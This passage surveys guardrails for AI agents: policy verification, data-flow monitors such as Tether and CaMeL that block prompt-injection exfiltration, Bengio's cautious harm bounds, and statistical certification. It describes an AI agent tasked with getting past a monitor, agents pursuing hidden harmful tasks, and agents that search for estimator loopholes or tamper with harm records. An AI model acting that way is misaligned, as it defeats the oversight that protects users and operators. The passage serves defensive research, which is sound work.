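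A solver works on a translation of the policy into logic, and a wrong translation would invalidate the proof. The developers of *SymCert*, which handles another policy language called Cedar, proved its translation correct in Lean, a computer proof checker. *SymCert* also turns the solver's counterexamples back into concrete requests. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always settle it.

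The boundary itself gets no such check. If it allows email to anyone, the prover will approve any policy on email recipients.

### Following data from its source

These comparisons consider one call at a time, as Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, point out, and an attack can consist entirely of calls that look harmless. In their example, an agent may read a company's confidential inventory and may upload a status report to an outside website. It then does the following:

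1. It uploads the report.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again.

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command must allow both or forbid both. Tether attaches a label to each file. The confidentiality levels are public, internal, sensitive and secret, in increasing order, and data can also be trusted or untrusted. A copy takes the label of the original, and a file that combines several sources takes the strictest of their labels. The report is therefore sensitive after the copy, and Tether blocks the upload that follows. It would also block the upload if the agent had first passed the inventory through ten temporary files.

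The agent has its own label, which rises when it reads something, because anything it writes afterwards may draw on what it read. This lets labels limit what untrusted text can trigger. Under the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, an agent that has read untrusted data can no longer obtain administrator rights or edit protected system files other than caches. A malicious web page may still mislead the model, but it cannot make the model take those actions.

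CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies labels to tool calls and also fixes the plan in advance. A model writes the plan as a short program from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program, records where each value came from and checks those origins whenever the program calls a tool.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill. The plan is to find the bill in the inbox, extract the amount and pay the supplier listed in the user's address book. An email containing the instruction "send everything to this account instead" cannot add a step, because the plan already exists. It might corrupt the amount, but the policy can stop it from redirecting the payment by requiring account numbers to come from the address book. With the £500 limit as well, an injected instruction can at most make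 the agent overpay the electricity company by a few hundred pounds.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts checks on the origin of data with a plain sandbox. If the sandbox permits outgoing email at all, an injected instruction can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. A check on the origin of the message's contents can block it even if it looks innocent.

This approach is limiting for tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to decide what happens. An agent cannot plan "do what my manager's email asks" before it reads the email. To pay a new supplier, it must take an account number from an invoice, so it has to stop and ask. CaMeL's plans also use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a purpose-built programming language instead, because several features of Python make it hard to guarantee in advance where data will go.

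Such designs also depend on knowing what each tool does. That is reasonable for "pay" or "send email", but a coding agent runs arbitrary commands, and one line can start a script that reads and sends anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds its network traffic at a gateway and records its requests to the operating system. It translates these into 11 basic actions, such as read, copy and upload. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy permits every action, and otherwise discards them. It cannot trace which bytes went where, so when a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats B as containing A. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a leak.

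### What Tether's proofs and tests cover

The tested policy has 24 rules, too many to be sure from reading them that they leave no gap. Sistla and colleagues therefore proved in Lean that seven properties of the policy hold for any starting state and any sequence of actions of any length. One property is that secret data never leaves the local machines. They used a language model to look for the proofs, which doesn't make the results less reliable because Lean accepts only valid proofs.

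The proofs start from the basic actions, so they depend on Tether having recognised every action correctly. The vehicle depends on its distance estimate in a similar way, but Tether's recognition step is conventional software, and engineers can repair each gap they find. Sistla and colleagues searched for gaps with random tests and with an AI agent told to get past the monitor. One early version overlooked hard links, which give a file a second name. Over three versions, the hostile agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. The zero comes from at most 150 rounds with one model, so at 95% confidence the true rate for that attacker could still be about 2%.

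They also replayed recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks. In some sessions the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a hidden harmful task. For comparison, they ran Auto Mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
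| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The reviewing model applied the list of permitted websites inconsistently, even when it was given the exact policy. It also failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than the proofs. It covers only sessions in which Tether can model every action, which excludes those that used databases or left programs running in the background. Tether can block such activity but cannot yet follow data through it. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so the benchmark was not a fresh test. Even taken at face value, 344 successes show only that the miss rate is below 0.9%, at 95% confidence.

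Monitors of this kind cannot detect some attacks. An agent that sabotages code in a file it has permission to edit breaks no rule about data flows, so detecting the sabotage requires understanding the code. Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22% in the other required a judgement about content.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files in passing. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate is a problem because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, a million sessions contain 100 attacks and produce about 47,000 false alarms, so about one block in 470 is genuine. A user who has to approve each blocked action will probably stop reading the warnings long before a genuine one appears.

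### A rule against deceptive email

Suppose the user also forbids deceptive email. The checker can read the recipient, the attachments and the labels on the data, but it cannot tell whether the message is deceptive, because that depends on facts outside the message. For example, "Your parcel is waiting, pay £2 to release it" is honest from a courier that has the parcel and fraudulent from anyone else.

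The checker therefore needs a learned predictor, such as a classifier that estimates the probability that each email is deceptive, and a rule such as "do not send if the score is above 0.2". As with the vehicle's estimated distance, the checker can enforce the rule on the score exactly, but it can give only a statistical guarantee about deception, which is what the user cares about. Suppose the agent writes a million emails, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and the classifier misses 2% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The agent obeys its rule every time, yet it sends 20 deceptive emails and fails to send 9,990 honest ones.

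Engineers can sometimes replace the judgement with an exact rule. They could restrict the agent's emails to fixed templates, such as "Your order [number] will arrive on [date]", with both fields taken from the company's records. Such an email can be deceptive only if the records are wrong. But an agent that can write nothing else is hardly better than the software that companies already use to send such messages, so for most purposes somebody has to estimate the probability of harm.

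### A cautious estimate for each action

Testing an agent in advance gives one estimate for the agent as a whole. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls such tests spot checks. Conditions in use may differ from test conditions, attackers may try things the testers did not, and an AI might recognise a test and behave well during it. The alternative is to estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it.

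Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to do this when nobody knows which account of the world is right. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. A majority vote can go wrong if the correct member is outvoted. Listening only to the most worried member is safe, but then one crank can stop everything. The compromise is to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible:

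1. The system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives.
2. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It asks each remaining theory how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, and takes the highest answer.
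4. It rejects the action if that answer is above a threshold C.

Suppose an agent wants to delete some old backups to free up space.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the backups | 90% | 0.1% |
| Another team still uses them | 9% | 30% |
| They are the only copy | 1% | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 3.7%. This is below C, which is 10%, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the deletion. With α = 0.05, the system keeps the top two theories, because 9% is more than 0.05 × 99%, and drops the bottom one, because 1% is less than 0.05 × 100%. The cautious estimate is then 30%, so the guardrail rejects the deletion. With α = 0.005, the system keeps all three theories and the estimate is 90%.

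### The theorem and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The proof is short:

1. Let W be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. Since the true theory generates the evidence, W does not rise on average.
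2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. (The running product that tests exchangeability relies on the same fact.)
3. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α.
4. Any theory with a probability above α survives the ranking, since the combined probability cannot exceed 1. The true theory is therefore always among those the system keeps, and the highest answer is at least as high as its answer.

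The evidence need not consist of independent examples, which is an advantage over conformal prediction for an agent whose own actions change what it sees. But the system's list of theories must be countable and include the true one, and the system must calculate the probabilities exactly. Someone also has to know roughly how much prior probability the true theory received. If that prior was one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁸, so any theory with one chance in 50 million of being right can block an action.

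A version for independent data does not need α. It multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the theory with the highest result. In the backups example, this is again the theory about the other team. Once the system has seen enough data, the chosen theory's estimate of the probability of harm is never below the true probability. The theorem requires all the theories to make different predictions, and it does not specify how much data is enough.

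Both results bound the risk of a single action. As with a shield that limits the risk per step, risk accumulates over repeated actions. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, give a 93% chance of harm overall.

### The exploding slot machine

The researchers tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known pattern of ten features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise a lever's average payout. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent gathers evidence about these theories by pulling levers. If a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable levers are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. Each game lasted up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000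 games for each setting.

With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few pulls and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did slightly better or slightly worse than one that averaged over the theories. This is disappointing for the method because the theorem applies only when α is small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁵.

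The average rate of overestimation can also be misleading. With large values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most actions, more often than the theory required, but it usually underestimated the risk of pulls with a true 50% chance of an explosion. The overestimates were mostly for less dangerous levers, where they were least useful.

When C was 10%, many agents died even with a guardrail that used the true theory, because it allowed a 10% risk on every pull.

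### What the authors leave unsolved

Bengio and colleagues list six problems that stand between the theorem and a working guardrail:

- **Overcaution.** Some simple theory will fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help to rule such theories out.
- **Calculating the probabilities.** Exact updating is feasible for 1,024 theories but not for theories about the real world. The researchers suggest training a neural network to approximate it.
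- **Finding the cautious theory.** The system has to search for it before every action.
- **Incomplete theories.** A full account of the world is too large to handle, so the bound would have to work with partial ones, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.
- **Defining harm.** Somebody has to turn a description in ordinary language into an event with a probability.
- **Errors in the estimator.** A neural network that approximates the bound will sometimes be wrong, and the agent may learn to find the loopholes.

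The last problem seems the most serious one to solve before anyone uses the method on a capable agent. An estimator's errors matter little if they fall at random, but an agent that wants to carry out a harmful plan, and can phrase or arrange it in many ways, will go ahead with whichever version passes. If the estimator wrongly passes one harmful version in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 unrelated versions has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. The merging vehicle unintentionally did the same thing when it picked the gap that its network overestimated most. The theorem doesn't protect against this because it assumes exact probabilities.

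Bengio argues that more computing power brings the approximate probabilities closer to the exact ones, so this kind of guardrail could improve as AI systems grow. That helps only if the estimator improves faster than the agent's ability to find the estimator's errors.

An agent might also interfere with the record of harm. One theory might predict actual harm and another recorded harm, and no evidence can distinguish them while the recording works. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the system keeps both theories until the recording first fails. The guardrail can therefore reject the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as a harm.

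### Certifying an agent from a sample of its work

A simpler statistical guarantee comes from applying the methods of the earlier sections to an agent's outputs. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, gave Claude Code 1,200 programming problems and counted an output as unsafe if it failed to compile, crashed or used a forbidden function. They observed an unsafe rate of 14.2% and reported upper bounds between 15.4% and 17.1% at 95% confidence. For an agent that browses the web, the observed rate was 8.9% and the upper bounds were between 10.1% and 11.7%.

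The lowest figure in each range comes from conformal prediction, but it does not follow from the paper's formula. Each output scores either 0 or 1, and the formula picks the level that 95% of the scores do not exceed. If 14.2% of the scores are 1, that level is 1, which is uninformative because it is the highest possible score. The exact Clopper–Pearson bound for 1,200 problems would be about 16%, so the other figures are at least about the right size. They also combine ordinary bugs with dangerous behaviour, and a user would want a separate bound for each.

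*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets users state a constraint, such as "the answer must be harmless", and the highest probability of violation they will accept. A classifier judges each candidate answer, and labelled examples determine how far to trust the classifier. As in ordinary testing, the number of examples required is inversely proportional to the accepted probability.

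### When an attacker chooses the input

Every bound of this kind describes an average over requests. If π(x) is the share of requests that are x, and f(x) is the chance that the agent fails on x, the average failure rate is

p = Σ π(x) f(x).

An attacker looks for the request x with the highest f(x) rather than drawing x from π. Even when p is low, f(x) can be 1 for a request that is rare enough under π, so a system with a certificate of one in a million can still have a request that works every time. Testers would be unlikely to come across that request, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and tell others.

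The attacker's requests also become part of π. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from someone whose attack works half the time. Those requests alone cause failures at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the certified figure, even though the agent has not changed.

Forecasts of the worst request among many, like those of Jones and colleagues, come closer to what a developer needs to know, but they also assume that future requests will resemble past ones. Tests with hostile testers provide evidence only about those testers. The payment limit avoids this weakness because its proof covers every input, regardless of who chose it or why. For an agent exposed to the public, that is probably the best argument for using exact rules wherever they can describe the harm.

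### A billion requests a day

If nobody attacks the agent and it fails only once in a million requests, it would still fail 1,000 times a day when handling a billion requests a day. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per request, it would fail once a day. Reducing failures to one a year would require a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹².

This much traffic removes one obstacle that the vehicle's engineers faced. The agent receives the three million requests needed for a claim of 10⁻⁶ in under five minutes, and the three billion for 10⁻⁹ in three days. Reliable verdicts on each request are still scarce, since people are too slow and a language model acting as judge would repeat its own mistakes.

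The harm from 1,000 failures a day depends on what the agent can do. If each failure is a payment to the wrong person, a £500 limit for each user caps the total loss at £500,000 a day, which a large company could insure. A quota can also limit harms that no rule can define. If an agent may email at most 20 new addresses a day, it can deceive at most 20 new people a day by email, whatever its classifier misses.
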